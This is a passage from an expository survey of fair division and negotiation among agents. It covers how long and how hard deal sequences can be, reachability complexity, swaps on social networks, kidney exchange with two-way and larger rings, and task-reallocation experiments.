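In the next three rounds the agents find the pile empty and stop playing. In each round, either a good leaves the pile or an agent stops playing, so there are never more rounds than agents and goods combined.

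To find a chain, Viswanathan and Zick draw a network of goods, with an arrow from one good to another if the owner of the first could replace it with the second without loss. They then look for a shortest path from a good that the chosen agent would gain from to a good in the pile. With matroid-rank utilities, the path should be a shortest one because an agent may appear on it more than once, and two replacements that are harmless separately may cause a loss together.

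A proof by contradiction shows that the result is Lorenz-dominating. Suppose some agents end up with less than they get in the Lorenz-dominating allocation for the chosen priority order, and consider the poorest of them. When this agent stopped playing, no agent had more than it gets in that allocation. Viswanathan and Zick show that there must then have been a chain from the pile to this agent, so the agent should not have stopped.

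Yankee Swap avoids the trap at (0, 1, 2) because agent 3 can't take a second good while poorer agents are still waiting for a chain. But all the goods have to start in the pile, so agents who already own goods would have to surrender them first, and some would get less back. In the example, agent 3 would put in two useful goods and receive one.

*Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* shows that agents can gain by lying if the tie-breaking rule depends on what they ask for. Suppose three agents want the same two goods and the rule favours anyone who asks for only one. If agents 1 and 2 would otherwise get the goods, agent 3 can secure one by pretending not to want the other. The procedure's fixed priority order, together with a rule that nobody receives goods they cannot use, removes this incentive. Agents who negotiate chains among themselves have no such order, so they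 lack this protection against dishonest reports.

### How much the optimal allocations differ

All Lorenz-dominating allocations have the same ordered utility vector, but an agent may get more utility in one than in another. Zhu and colleagues prove that this difference is at most one unit for both 0-1 and matroid-rank utilities.

With 0-1 utilities, they sort the agents into layers according to the utility each can have in an optimal allocation. In some layers, every agent has utility $d$ in all optimal allocations, while in others each agent has $d$ in some optimal allocations and $d-1$ in the rest. The goods that anyone needs fall into matching layers, and every optimal allocation gives each layer's goods to the agents in that layer.

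In every optimal allocation of the furniture example, Ann gets the picture, Bob gets the desk and Carlos gets the cushion. Either Bob or Carlos may have the chair, so one of them has two goods and the other has one, while Ann always has one. The transfers that only trade places can move the chair between Bob and Carlos, but they can never move the picture away from Ann without making the allocation worse.

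This pattern does not hold for general matroid-rank utilities, although the one-unit limit still does. With 0-1 utilities, the one-unit difference disappears if agents can share goods or hold lotteries for them. For example, Bob and Carlos could each have the chair half the time, giving each an average utility of 1.5.

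## How many deals it takes and how hard they are to find

Agents who are guaranteed to reach an optimum may still take impractically long to get there. The sequence of deals may be very long if they choose deals carelessly. If they can make only small deals, even the shortest sequence may be very long, or there may be no sequence that leads to the allocation they want. Each deal may also be hard to find, even if they need only a few.

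### The longest possible sequence

Under every acceptance rule so far that guarantees an optimum, the agents never return to an allocation they have left. Since $n$ agents and $m$ goods have $n^m$ allocations, no sequence can have more than $n^m - 1$ deals. Schneckenburger and colleagues prove that a sequence of Atkinson deals, which lower the Atkinson inequality index, can reach this maximum. They construct utilities for which no two allocations have the same index, so the agents can visit every allocation in turn, from the most unequal to the least.

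For two agents, the construction uses prime numbers. Each agent numbers the $2^m$ bundles in some order. Agent 1 values its $j$-th bundle at $2^j$, and agent 2 values its $k$-th bundle at $3^k$. If another allocation, with numbers $j'$ and $k'$, had the same index, then

$$2^{j}\,3^{k}\,(2^{j'}+3^{k'})^2 = 2^{j'}\,3^{k'}\,(2^{j}+3^{k})^2.$$

A power of 2 plus a power of 3 is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. The left side therefore has exactly $j$ factors of 2 and the right side $j'$, so $j = j'$, and likewise $k = k'$. The argument would fail with a third agent who has powers of 5, since 2 + 3 + 5 is divisible by 5. For larger groups, Schneckenburger and colleagues choose the values one at a time, making each too large to cause a tie with the earlier ones.

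Nobody has preferences like these, but much simpler ones also allow long sequences. Suppose two agents agree that three goods are worth 1, 2 and 4, and agent 2 starts with all of them:

| Deal | Agent 1 then holds | Utilities of agents 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | (0, 7) |
| Agent 1 receives the 1 | 1 | (1, 6) |
| Agent 1 trades the 1 for the 2 | 2 | (2, 5) |
| Agent 1 receives the 1 again | 1, 2 | (3, 4) |

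If $m$ goods are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, and each deal raises the value of agent 1's bundle by 1, the two agents can make $2^{m-1} - 1$ deals, or 524,287 for twenty goods. The least valuable good changes hands in every deal. Schneckenburger and colleagues prove that this is the maximum for two agents with identical additive utilities, because exchanging the two whole bundles never changes the index. They extend the result to larger groups, provided an empty bundle may be worth something. The maximum for $n$ agents is one less than the number of ways to divide the goods into at most $n$ bundles, which is 9,841 deals for three agents with ten goods.

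With additive utilities and side payments, one-item transfers take far fewer steps. A good moves only to an agent who values it more than its current holder does, so it can move at most $n-1$ times, and there are at most $m(n-1)$ transfers in total. For ten agents and twenty goods, the maximum is 180. Fewer steps are needed because each good adds to total utility independently of the others. Whether moving a good reduces inequality, however, depends on who holds everything else, so the same good may have to move back and forth between agents.

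Endriss and Maudet compared different kinds of deal in this respect in *On the Communication Complexity of Multilateral Trading* (2005), and Dunne extended the comparison. In both the additive case with payments and the 0-1 case without them, $m$ one-item transfers are enough if the agents choose them well. With 0-1 utilities they don't even have to choose well. (Reaching a Lorenz-dominating allocation may also take narrowing chains. Once no goods are wasted, the sum of squared utilities limits these to $m^2/2$.)

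If utilities are unrestricted, the limit on the number of Pareto-improving deals lies in between. Each agent has at most $2^m$ utility levels and its utility never falls, so its utility can rise at most $2^m - 1$ times. Every deal raises at least one agent's utility, so a sequence has at most $n(2^m - 1)$ deals. For ten agents and twenty goods, this is about ten million, compared with a general limit of almost $10^{20}$.

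These limits describe agents who always make the smallest improvement available. Suppose instead that no two allocations tie and that the agents pick at random among all the deals that would be an improvement. If $r$ allocations are better than the current one, the expected number of remaining deals is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{r},$$

which is close to the natural logarithm of $r$. Even from the worst of $10^{20}$ allocations, the agents would need only about 47 deals on average.

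However, they would still have to find those 47 deals. If they proposed allocations at random and accepted every improvement, they would reach the optimum only when somebody happened to propose it, which would take about $10^{20}$ proposals on average. A low number of deals is therefore a poor guide to how much work the agents have to do. Schneckenburger and colleagues suggest running simulations with realistic preferences to find out how long sequences usually are and how complicated their deals become.

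### When only small deals are allowed

A single unrestricted deal can always reach an optimum. If the agents may make only one-item transfers, and each transfer must be acceptable, even the shortest sequence of deals can be exponentially long. Dunne proved this with a construction for two agents.

With two agents, agent 1's bundle determines the whole allocation, and a one-item transfer adds one good to that bundle or removes one. Dunne chooses a route through the allocations on which two allocations are one transfer apart exactly when they are consecutive. The total utility is 1 at the first allocation on the route, 2 at the second, and so on, and 0 everywhere else. With side payments, a deal is acceptable exactly when it raises the total, so agents on the route can only follow it one allocation at a time. Any transfer off the route would drop the total to 0, and no single transfer skips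 ahead.

Dunne's example with four goods has eight allocations:

| Total utility | Agent 1 holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing |
| 2 | $r_1$ |
| 3 | $r_1, r_3$ |
| 4 | $r_1, r_2, r_3$ |
| 5 | $r_2, r_3$ |
| 6 | $r_2, r_3, r_4$ |
| 7 | $r_2, r_4$ |
| 8 | $r_1, r_2, r_4$ |

Agent 1 ends up with three more goods. This would take three transfers if the agents accepted temporary losses, but it takes seven because they don't. Agent 1 has to give $r_1$ back and acquire it again later, and it has to hold $r_3$ temporarily.

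Such routes are known as snakes in the box, and coding theorists have studied them since the 1950s. For seven or more goods, the longest ones have at least

$$\frac{77}{256}\cdot 2^m - 2$$

steps, so they pass through almost a third of all allocations. With twenty goods, the agents would need at least 315,390 transfers to achieve what one unrestricted deal could do.

Dunne uses the same route for other acceptance rules by changing only the utilities. For Pareto-improving transfers, agent 1 gains one unit of utility at each step and agent 2 is indifferent. For equitable transfers, both agents gain one unit. For Pigou-Dalton transfers, agent 1 gains one unit and agent 2, who starts with much higher utility, loses one. All these results also hold for larger groups.

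The utilities are very strange, as Dunne admits, since agent 1 values some bundles highly and almost identical ones not at all. But even if utilities must be monotonic, the shortest sequence can grow in proportion to $2^{m/2}$, the square root of the number of allocations.

The sequence of deals can also be exponentially long when each deal is limited to two agents but can involve any number of goods. In *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*, Dunne and Chevaleyre restate a result of Dunne's that, with three agents and $m \geq 6$ goods, there are cases where the only acceptable sequence of two-agent deals has length at least of order $2^{m/3}$. So even when two-agent deals can replace a coalitional deal, there may be too many of them to be practical.

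Allowing a few transfers that lower the total does not always shorten these sequences enough, even for monotonic utilities. Dunne asked whether agents could complete every beneficial reallocation in a reasonable number of steps if the number of such exceptions grew more slowly than $m$, and they cannot. Suppose agent 1 owns a set of $m$ stamps and values each at 2, while agent 2 values each stamp at 1 but the complete set at $2m+1$. Giving agent 2 the whole set would raise the total from $2m$ to $2m+1$. But each of the first $m-1$ stamps that moves to agent 2 lowers the total by 1, so any sequence of one-item transfers that gives agent 2 the set needs at least $m-1$ exceptions.

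### Deciding whether the agents can get there

Agents who know of a better allocation may want to know whether they can reach it through acceptable one-item transfers. In 2005, Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence showed that deciding this is NP-hard. Dunne and Chevaleyre proved that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. Classical planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a series of actions that leads to a goal, is about equally hard.

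The length of the sequences helps explain the difference. Problems in NP have solutions that are easy to check. With twenty goods, a sequence can have 315,390 transfers, and this number grows exponentially as goods are added, so the sequence is too long to check easily. But a computer can explore the sequences without much memory, because it never has to store a whole one. In housing markets, where sequences of swaps are always short, Brandt and Wilczynski's reachability problems are only as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

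To prove that the problem is as hard as any other in PSPACE, Dunne and Chevaleyre make the deals simulate a computation. The goods represent the contents of a computer's memory and a counter that goes up at every step. The utilities rule out any allocation that does not fit the computation, and the rising counter makes each completed step an improvement. Since one step may change many parts of the memory, but the agents can transfer only one good at a time, the goods represent two copies of the memory. The agents use one copy as a reference while they update the other, then update the first to match.

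This version has five agents and an arbitrary measure of how good an allocation is. Dunne and Chevaleyre turn it into a case with ordinary utilities and only two agents, one of whom values every bundle at 0. That agent will give or take anything, so all the difficulty comes from the other agent's preferences. The problem is just as hard without money, because a transfer that raises total utility in this case is a Pareto improvement. They prove the same result for deals in which the two agents swap one good each.

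These results assume that a short program describes each utility function. If agents instead listed a value for every bundle, each list would have $2^m$ entries for $m$ goods. A method could then be fast relative to the length of the list and still be far too slow to use with fifty goods.

Dunne and Chevaleyre also consider questions that someone designing a negotiation might ask:

| Question about one-item transfers with payments | Difficulty |
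|---|---|
| Can the agents get from a given start to a given better allocation? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can they get from a given start to the highest total utility? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does every sequence, from every start, end at the highest total utility? | coNP-complete |

The last question is probably the easiest, because the answer is no if there is even one allocation where no transfer raises the total but another allocation has a higher total. Checking the transfers is quick, since there are only $m(n-1)$ of them. A designer therefore doesn't have to follow any sequence of deals to look for allocations where agents get stuck.

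Reachability is also difficult if every allocation along the way must be fair. *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges* (Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2024) studies whether agents can get from one allocation that is envy-free up to one good to another by exchanging one good for one good, when every allocation in between must also be envy-free up to one good. Nobody has to gain from an exchange. Even so, two agents with additive utilities may be unable to reach the second allocation, and deciding reachability is again PSPACE-complete in general. Two agents with identical utilities or with 0-1 utilities can always reach it, provided that each agent has the same number of goods in both allocations.

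### Trading along a network

The deals discussed so far could involve any of the agents. In *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet also consider agents who can deal only with those they are linked to in a social network. They assume that agents envy only those they can see, and they give conditions under which deals with payments lead to an allocation without envy of this kind. They argue that efficiency does not adapt to networks as naturally as envy does.

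Suppose three agents are in a line and each can deal only with its neighbours. Agent 1 has a good that it values at 4, agent 2 values the good at 0, and agent 3 values it at 7. Agents 1 and 3 could agree on a price if they could deal with each other, but agent 2 will not pay 4 for the good unless it can count on selling it to agent 3. The strongest guarantee for two-agent deals, which covers one-item transfers with payments and additive utilities, can therefore fail when a single link is missing.

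*Object Allocation via Swaps along a Social Network* (Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski, 2017) studies networks in which each agent holds one object. Two linked agents may swap if both prefer what they receive. Since agents accept only better objects, an object can never return to an agent who gave it up. In a line of three agents, the two at the ends can't exchange their objects through the one in the middle, because the middle agent would have to take back its original object.

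If the network is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, every object has only one possible route to its destination. This makes it easy to decide whether the agents can reach a given assignment:

1. Look for two neighbours who each hold an object that has to cross the link between them next.
2. These two agents have to swap with each other before either can trade with anyone else, so let them do it now. If either would lose from the swap, the assignment is out of reach.
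3. Repeat until everyone has the right object. If no suitable pair is left before then, the assignment is also out of reach.

Deciding whether a particular agent can obtain a particular object is harder, because the other objects may end up anywhere. There are many ways to persuade the agents along the route to pass the object on, and one choice may rule out another. Gourvès and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even on trees.

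They left open the case in which the agents stand in a line and the agent who wants the object may be anywhere on it. Bentert, Chen and colleagues (2019) settled this case with an efficient algorithm in *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths*. They also showed that, for general networks, the problem is easy if each agent's preference list has at most three objects and NP-hard if the lists can have four.

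### Finding the next deal

Even without a network, the agents may have very few acceptable deals among many possible ones. Chevaleyre and colleagues give an example with three agents and four goods:

| | $g_1$ or $g_2$ alone | $g_3$ or $g_4$ alone | all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Each agent values a set of goods at the sum of their individual values, except that agent 2 values the complete set at 18 instead of 16. Agent 2 starts with everything, so the total value is 18, although another allocation would give 20. Eight one-item transfers are possible, but none is acceptable, because selling any single good would lower agent 2's value by 6 and nobody would pay more than 5 for it. Allowing all two-agent deals raises the number to 30, and still none is acceptable. Of all 80 possible deals, five raise the total,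 and each involves all three agents.

With so few goods, the agents can go through the whole list. With more goods, they can still check every one-item transfer but not every two-agent deal, because two agents with 50 goods between them have more than $10^{15}$ possible deals. Two-agent deals are simpler to carry out than coalitional deals, but they may still be hard to find.

This difficulty remains with additive utilities when there is no money. Suppose agent 1 has stamps worth 14, 23, 31, 45 and 52 to both agents. Agent 2 has a painting that it values at 99 and agent 1 values at 99.5. Agent 1 will not give away stamps for nothing, so the only possible Pareto improvement is to exchange some stamps for the painting. The exchanged stamps must be worth at least 99 to satisfy agent 2 and at most 99.5 to satisfy agent 1. Because their values are whole numbers, they must add up to exactly 99,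 and the stamps worth 23, 31 and 45 do.

If both agents valued the painting at one unit more, agent 1 would have to find stamps worth exactly 100, and no selection adds up to that, so the initial allocation would be Pareto-optimal. Deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Any instance of it can take the place of the stamps, so checking for a Pareto improvement is at least as hard, even for two agents with additive utilities.

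*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) cites a 2009 result by de Keijzer and colleagues that testing whether a given allocation is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete when utilities are additive. Finding some Pareto-optimal allocation is easy, though, because giving each good to whoever values it most produces one.

The test becomes easy if improvements may divide the goods, because linear programming, a standard method, can then find a Pareto improvement or prove that none exists. An allocation with no such improvement is called fractionally Pareto-efficient. It is also Pareto-optimal in the usual sense, but some Pareto-optimal allocations are not fractionally Pareto-efficient. For example, if the painting is valued at 100 and 100.5, agent 1 could offer whole stamps worth 99 and a small piece of another.

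Barman and colleagues use this stricter standard to avoid testing for Pareto optimality. Their algorithm starts from an efficient allocation and moves goods between agents until the result is envy-free up to one good. Throughout, it prices every good so that each agent holds only goods that give it the most utility for their price. As in Feldman's theorem about divisible goods, such prices guarantee that no reallocation is a Pareto improvement. The algorithm is fast if the values are not too large. However, it distributes the goods from scratch, so an agent who already owns some may end up worse off, and it does not find a Pareto improvement for the owners of the stamps and the painting.

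Maximising egalitarian welfare is hard even when all agents have the same additive utilities. Schneckenburger and colleagues use a problem called 3-Partition to prove that it is hard to decide whether such agents can reach perfect equality. In 3-Partition, we are given $3q$ whole numbers that add up to $qT$, each greater than $T/4$ and less than $T/2$, and must decide whether they can be divided into $q$ groups of three that each add up to $T$.

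This becomes an allocation problem if each number is a good worth that amount to each of $q$ agents. If a suitable division exists, each agent can receive one group and have a utility of $T$. Conversely, if all agents have the same utility, it must be $T$, because the total is $qT$. Each agent must then have exactly three goods, since any two are worth less than $T$ and any four are worth more.

The same argument applies to egalitarian welfare, because the worst-off agent can have $T$ only if everyone does. Finding the highest egalitarian welfare is therefore NP-hard. Unlike subset sum, 3-Partition remains hard when the numbers are fairly small. With 50 stamps worth at most 1,000 each, a computer could list every total a selection can have, since there are at most 50,001 of them. No comparable shortcut is known for dividing goods equally among many agents.

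Negotiation by equitable deals always ends at the highest egalitarian welfare. If the agents could quickly find an equitable deal whenever one existed, and never needed very many, a computer could imitate them to solve 3-Partition quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for 3-Partition exists. If they are right, then however the agents choose their deals, they will sometimes need a very long sequence of them or face one that is very hard to find.

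## What larger deals add in practice: kidney exchange and trading experiments

The worst-case results leave open how often agents need large deals and how much they lose without them. Kidney exchange is the best-measured case, because economists have calculated how many transplants the same patients could receive from two-way exchanges alone and how many more larger exchanges would add. Computer scientists have also run experiments in which software agents trade tasks through different kinds of deals.

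### Why patients exchange donors

People can live with one kidney, so many patients have a relative or friend willing to donate. But the kidney may not suit the patient. Donors with blood type O can give to patients of any blood type, type A to A or AB patients, type B to B or AB patients, and type AB only to AB patients. Patients may also have antibodies against a particular donor's tissue.

Two such incompatible pairs can make a two-way exchange if each donor's kidney suits the other pair's patient. In a three-way exchange, three pairs form a ring and each donor gives to the next pair's patient. The pairs are the agents, so a two-way exchange is a swap and a three-way exchange is a cyclic deal. Pairs in the United States cannot use side payments, because a 1984 law forbids buying and selling kidneys.

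In the 0-1 model, agents give away goods they don't need. In kidney exchange, a donor whose kidney is useless to their own patient doesn't simply give it away, because they want that patient to get a kidney in return. Pairs also can't carry out a large ring of exchanges as a series of swaps, as agents sometimes can in a housing market, because nobody can receive a kidney and later trade it on.

Surgeons perform all the operations in an exchange at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had received a kidney. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, think American law would be unlikely to allow a binding contract to prevent this. A two-way exchange takes four simultaneous operations and a three-way exchange takes six. From 2001 to 2004, the 14 transplant centres in New England carried out only five two-way exchanges.

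### What two-way exchange can achieve

Surgeons in New England told Roth and colleagues that they would probably start with two-way exchanges. They also said that all compatible kidneys from healthy living donors were about equally good, although many European specialists disagreed. If patients care only about whether a kidney is compatible, then among plans that use only two-way exchanges, all the Pareto-optimal ones give the same number of transplants.

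A hospital can therefore go down a priority list and include each patient who can still be included, without reducing the total number of transplants. Including a patient never excludes more than one patient of lower priority. Roth and colleagues also prove that patients can't improve their chances under this procedure by hiding a willing donor or refusing a compatible kidney.

The pairs may still need a central clearinghouse to find such a plan. Suppose four pairs are in a line and each can exchange only with its neighbours. If pairs 2 and 3 exchange, the patients in pairs 1 and 4 get no kidney. All four patients would get one if pair 1 exchanged with pair 2 and pair 3 with pair 4. Both plans use only two-way exchanges, but switching from the first to the second changes the outcome for every pair, and it is impossible once surgeons have operated on pairs 2 and 3.

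Roth and colleagues also consider lotteries over plans, in which a patient's utility is the probability of receiving a transplant. If patient 1 can exchange with either patient 2 or patient 3, but 2 and 3 can't exchange with each other, a coin toss gives the three patients chances of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. They prove that among the sets of chances that lotteries over two-way exchanges can produce, there is always one that Lorenz dominates all the others.

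A larger example has 16 patients:

| Patients | Situation | Chance of a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Always have a partner | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | Can exchange only with patient 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 to 11 | Patient 5 and two groups of three compete for patient 2 | 5/7 |
| 12 to 16 | Any four of them can form two exchanges | 4/5 |

Within each group of three, any two patients can exchange. If a group gets patient 2 as an extra partner, all three members receive a kidney. Otherwise, one of them goes without a kidney. Patient 2 can exchange with only one patient, either patient 5 or a member of one of the two groups, so two of these seven patients go without. The lottery spreads that risk evenly among the seven. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Egalitarian Pairwise Kidney Exchange*, developed fast algorithms for finding such lotteries.

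The lottery is the best possible only if exchanges are limited to two pairs. A three-way exchange would serve everyone in a group of three, so neither group would need patient 2, who could then exchange with patient 5. Transplants would rise from 12 to at least 14, and nobody's chances would fall.

Larger exchanges also create a conflict between priority and the number of transplants. In another example from Roth and colleagues, patient 1 can either exchange with patient 4 or join a ring with patients 2 and 3. The ring gives three transplants instead of two, but if patient 4 has the highest priority, a strict priority rule requires the exchange with patient 4. Both plans are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto efficiency doesn't determine which is better.

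### Adding three-way and four-way exchanges

*Efficient Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2007) examines larger exchanges using an example with nine patient-donor pairs. An A-B pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with blood type B. The example has one pair each of O-A, O-B, B-A and B-O, two of A-B, and three of A-A. The A-A and B-O pairs need an exchange because of antibodies.

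| Exchanges allowed | Best plan | Transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | A-B with B-A, A-A with A-A, B-O with O-B | 6 |
| Two-way and three-way | A-B with B-A, all three A-A pairs, and B-O with O-A and A-B | 8 |

One extra transplant comes from the odd number of A-A pairs, a problem that matters less as the pool grows. The other comes from better use of the O donor, who now allows three transplants instead of two. This gain persists in large pools because O donors can give to anyone and so are rare among incompatible pairs.

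The larger plan is not a Pareto improvement on the smaller one, because the patient in the O-B pair loses her place. Pareto-improving changes to the smaller plan would stop at seven transplants, after adding the third A-A pair. Going to eight serves the utilitarian aim of maximising transplants but leaves somebody worse off.

### Why very large exchanges add so little

Roth and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the maximum number of transplants can be reached without exchanges among more than four pairs. They assume that patients have no antibodies against other patients' donors, that the pool is large enough that some pairs of each hard-to-match type, such as O-A, are always left over, and that no pair of a type such as A-A is the only one of its kind.

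The proof uses the fact that there are only four blood types. In any ring of five pairs, at least two patients must have the same type, so each can take the kidney meant for the other.

1. If neither of the two was due to receive a kidney from the other's donor, exchanging their kidneys splits the ring into two smaller rings.
2. If one of them was, the ring can leave out the pair whose donor was going to give to the other patient. This donor's blood type also suits the patient in their own pair, so the pair is in demand. If its patient and donor have different types, a pair with the opposite types is still waiting and could exchange with it. The original plan would then not have been the largest possible.
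3. If the patient and donor have the same type, there is another pair like theirs. The omitted pair can either join that pair's exchange or form a two-way exchange with it.

If compatibility has a similar structure, the same argument works for any number of types $n$, and exchanges among more than $n$ pairs are unnecessary. Roth and colleagues suggest holiday homes as an example, where each family can use any house at least as large as it needs.

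The ring in which each agent wants only the next agent's good has as many types as agents, so the theorem sets no useful limit there. The same is true of the cases Dunne constructed in which deals among slightly fewer agents fail or take exponentially long. Kidney exchange shows that a small number of types can rule out preferences that make a given deal unavoidable. This is consistent with the results above and with the necessity theorem, which establishes only that such preferences exist.

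### How many transplants each size adds

To find out how much the simplifying assumptions matter, Roth and colleagues used American data on blood types and antibodies to simulate 500 random pools of incompatible pairs for each pool size. They then calculated the highest possible number of transplants in each pool. The averages were as follows.

| Pairs in the pool | Two-way only | Up to three-way | Up to four-way | Any size |
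|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.86 | 11.27 | 11.82 | 11.99 |
| 50 | 21.79 | 27.27 | 27.99 | 28.09 |
| 100 | 49.71 | 59.71 | 60.35 | 60.39 |

With 100 pairs, three-way exchanges add ten transplants and four-way exchanges add fewer than one. All larger exchanges together add about 0.04. In 485 of the 500 pools of this size, exchanges among at most four pairs were enough to reach the maximum.

Limiting exchanges to two pairs loses many more transplants, 26% of those possible in a pool of 25 pairs and 18% in a pool of 100. In the simulations of single-peaked housing markets, by contrast, adding three-way exchanges did not significantly change average satisfaction. Agents in those markets could trade the same good several times and might still get their second choice if they missed their first, whereas a kidney moves only once and is either compatible or not.

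The number of pairs in the pool matters as much as the size of the exchanges. Two-way exchange serves about 50% of patients in a pool of 100, slightly more than the 48% that exchanges of any size can serve in a pool of 25. Hospitals that can manage only two-way exchanges might therefore serve more patients by pooling them than by attempting larger exchanges separately.

Roth and colleagues see this as a partial answer to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that barter rarely works because two people must each want what the other has. Jevons thought money was the solution. A large pool and a clearinghouse can partly solve this problem without money, but they cannot make up for the shortage of O donors, which leaves many O patients with A or B donors without a kidney.

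Waiting for more pairs to arrive before carrying out exchanges also increases the number of transplants. In a second set of simulations, pairs arrived one at a time and surgeons carried out an exchange as soon as one was possible. With 100 pairs and no limit on the size of exchanges, this gave 54.36 transplants on average. Waiting for all the pairs and then using only two-way and three-way exchanges gave 59.71. An early exchange can use up a donor who would have been more useful later, and surgeons can't reverse it. However, these simulations don't count the harm to patients who have to wait.

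The simulated pairs were unrelated by blood, and the model used only three levels of antibody sensitivity, so the exact numbers may not hold for real patients. Evidence from real patients also suggests that larger exchanges would let more of them take part. In a database of patients with incompatible donors that Susan Saidman compiled at Massachusetts General Hospital, 18% could have taken part in two-way exchanges, and 27% could have taken part if larger exchanges were also possible.

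Large exchanges are also harder to organise. A three-way exchange requires six patients and donors to be ready for surgery at once, so a delay is more likely than in a two-way exchange, which requires four. The best set of exchanges is computationally easy to find when only two-way exchanges are allowed, but hard to find in general when three-way exchanges are included. Roth and colleagues found that standard optimisation software could still solve cases of practical size. They concluded that the New England programme should start by looking for exchanges among two or three pairs.

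### Chains started by an unpaired donor

Some people are willing to give a kidney to a stranger without asking for one in return. Such a donor can start a chain by giving to the patient in one incompatible pair. That pair's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. The last donor can give to someone on the waiting list who has no donor.

Unlike a ring, a chain doesn't require simultaneous surgery. If the operations in a ring happen one after another, the first donor gives a kidney before their own patient receives one. If a later donor then backs out, that patient has no kidney and the pair has nothing left to trade. In a chain, every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient loses an expected transplant but still has a willing donor and can join another exchange. The operations can therefore be spread over weeks or months, and the chain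 can include more pairs than surgeons could operate on at once.

Every patient gains in these kidney chains, whereas only the last agent gains in the transfer chains that equalise 0-1 utilities. If surgeons spread the operations out, each step involves only one donor and one patient, so the chain doesn't need a large simultaneous deal. It does need trust, because a purely self-interested pair would not accept such a step: the donor's own patient already has a kidney, so the donor gains nothing by keeping the promise.

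Chains also depend on unpaired donors, who were so rare in 2005 that Roth and colleagues left them out of their model of two-way exchange.

### Experiments with different kinds of deal

In kidney exchange, each pair offers one kidney and wants exactly one. Martin Andersson and Tuomas Sandholm instead studied agents who can hold many tasks and pay one another to take them over. Their test problem was a version of the travelling salesman problem with several salesmen, in which each agent has to visit all the places assigned to it and the aim is to lower total travel costs.

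Moving several tasks at once can help when agents have to travel to do them. Suppose agent 1 has two deliveries in a village 10 km from its depot, and agent 2's depot is only 6 km from the village. Agent 1 drives 20 km there and back, while agent 2 would drive 12 km if it took both deliveries. But if agent 2 takes only one, both agents have to drive to the village, and the total rises to 32 km. A cluster deal, which passes several tasks from one agent to another, avoids this problem without involving a third agent.

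Andersson and Sandholm (2000), in *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, compared sequences of one-item transfers, cluster deals, swaps and multiagent deals. Mixing kinds of deal led to significantly better allocations than using one kind throughout, and did so faster. The best sequences used only one-item transfers and cluster deals, both of which involve two agents. Swaps and multiagent deals quickly led to poor allocations from which the agents could find no further improving deal of the same kind.

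A swap leaves both agents with as many tasks as before, so an agent that starts with too many will still have too many after any number of swaps. This is probably part of the explanation for the swap results. Cyclic deals have the same limitation.

In earlier experiments, Andersson and Sandholm had tested each kind of deal separately. One-item transfers gave the lowest total costs when there were many agents relative to the number of tasks, and cluster deals did best when there were few agents. This makes sense, since agents with many tasks are more likely to have several in the same area, which are worth passing on together.

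Andersson and Sandholm also found that the number of deals of a given kind did not always fall as the negotiation went on, because one deal can make another worthwhile. In the village example, suppose a third agent also has a delivery there. Before the cluster deal, agent 2 would have to drive 12 km to take it over. Afterwards, agent 2 is going to the village anyway and can take the extra delivery with almost no extra driving.

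These results are consistent with Sandholm's earlier theorem that each kind of deal can improve some assignments that the others cannot. The experiments compare average results after a limited time, and a group that uses only one-item transfers and cluster deals may do well on average but still sometimes stop at an assignment that only a coalitional deal can improve. The experiments provide little evidence about agents without money, or about groups that want to help their worst-off member, because Andersson and Sandholm judged assignments by total cost.

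Coalitional deals may be more useful for improving an allocation that is already fairly good. In *K-Swaps*, Zheng and Koenig designed a procedure for cooperative agents that starts from a given assignment of tasks and finds all exchanges of several tasks among several agents that lower the team's total cost. Each agent typically has to share only a small part of its calculations with the others. In experiments, these exchanges reduced the total cost of assignments produced by several existing methods. But because the agents were working for a common goal, an exchange could go ahead even if it made one of them worse off.
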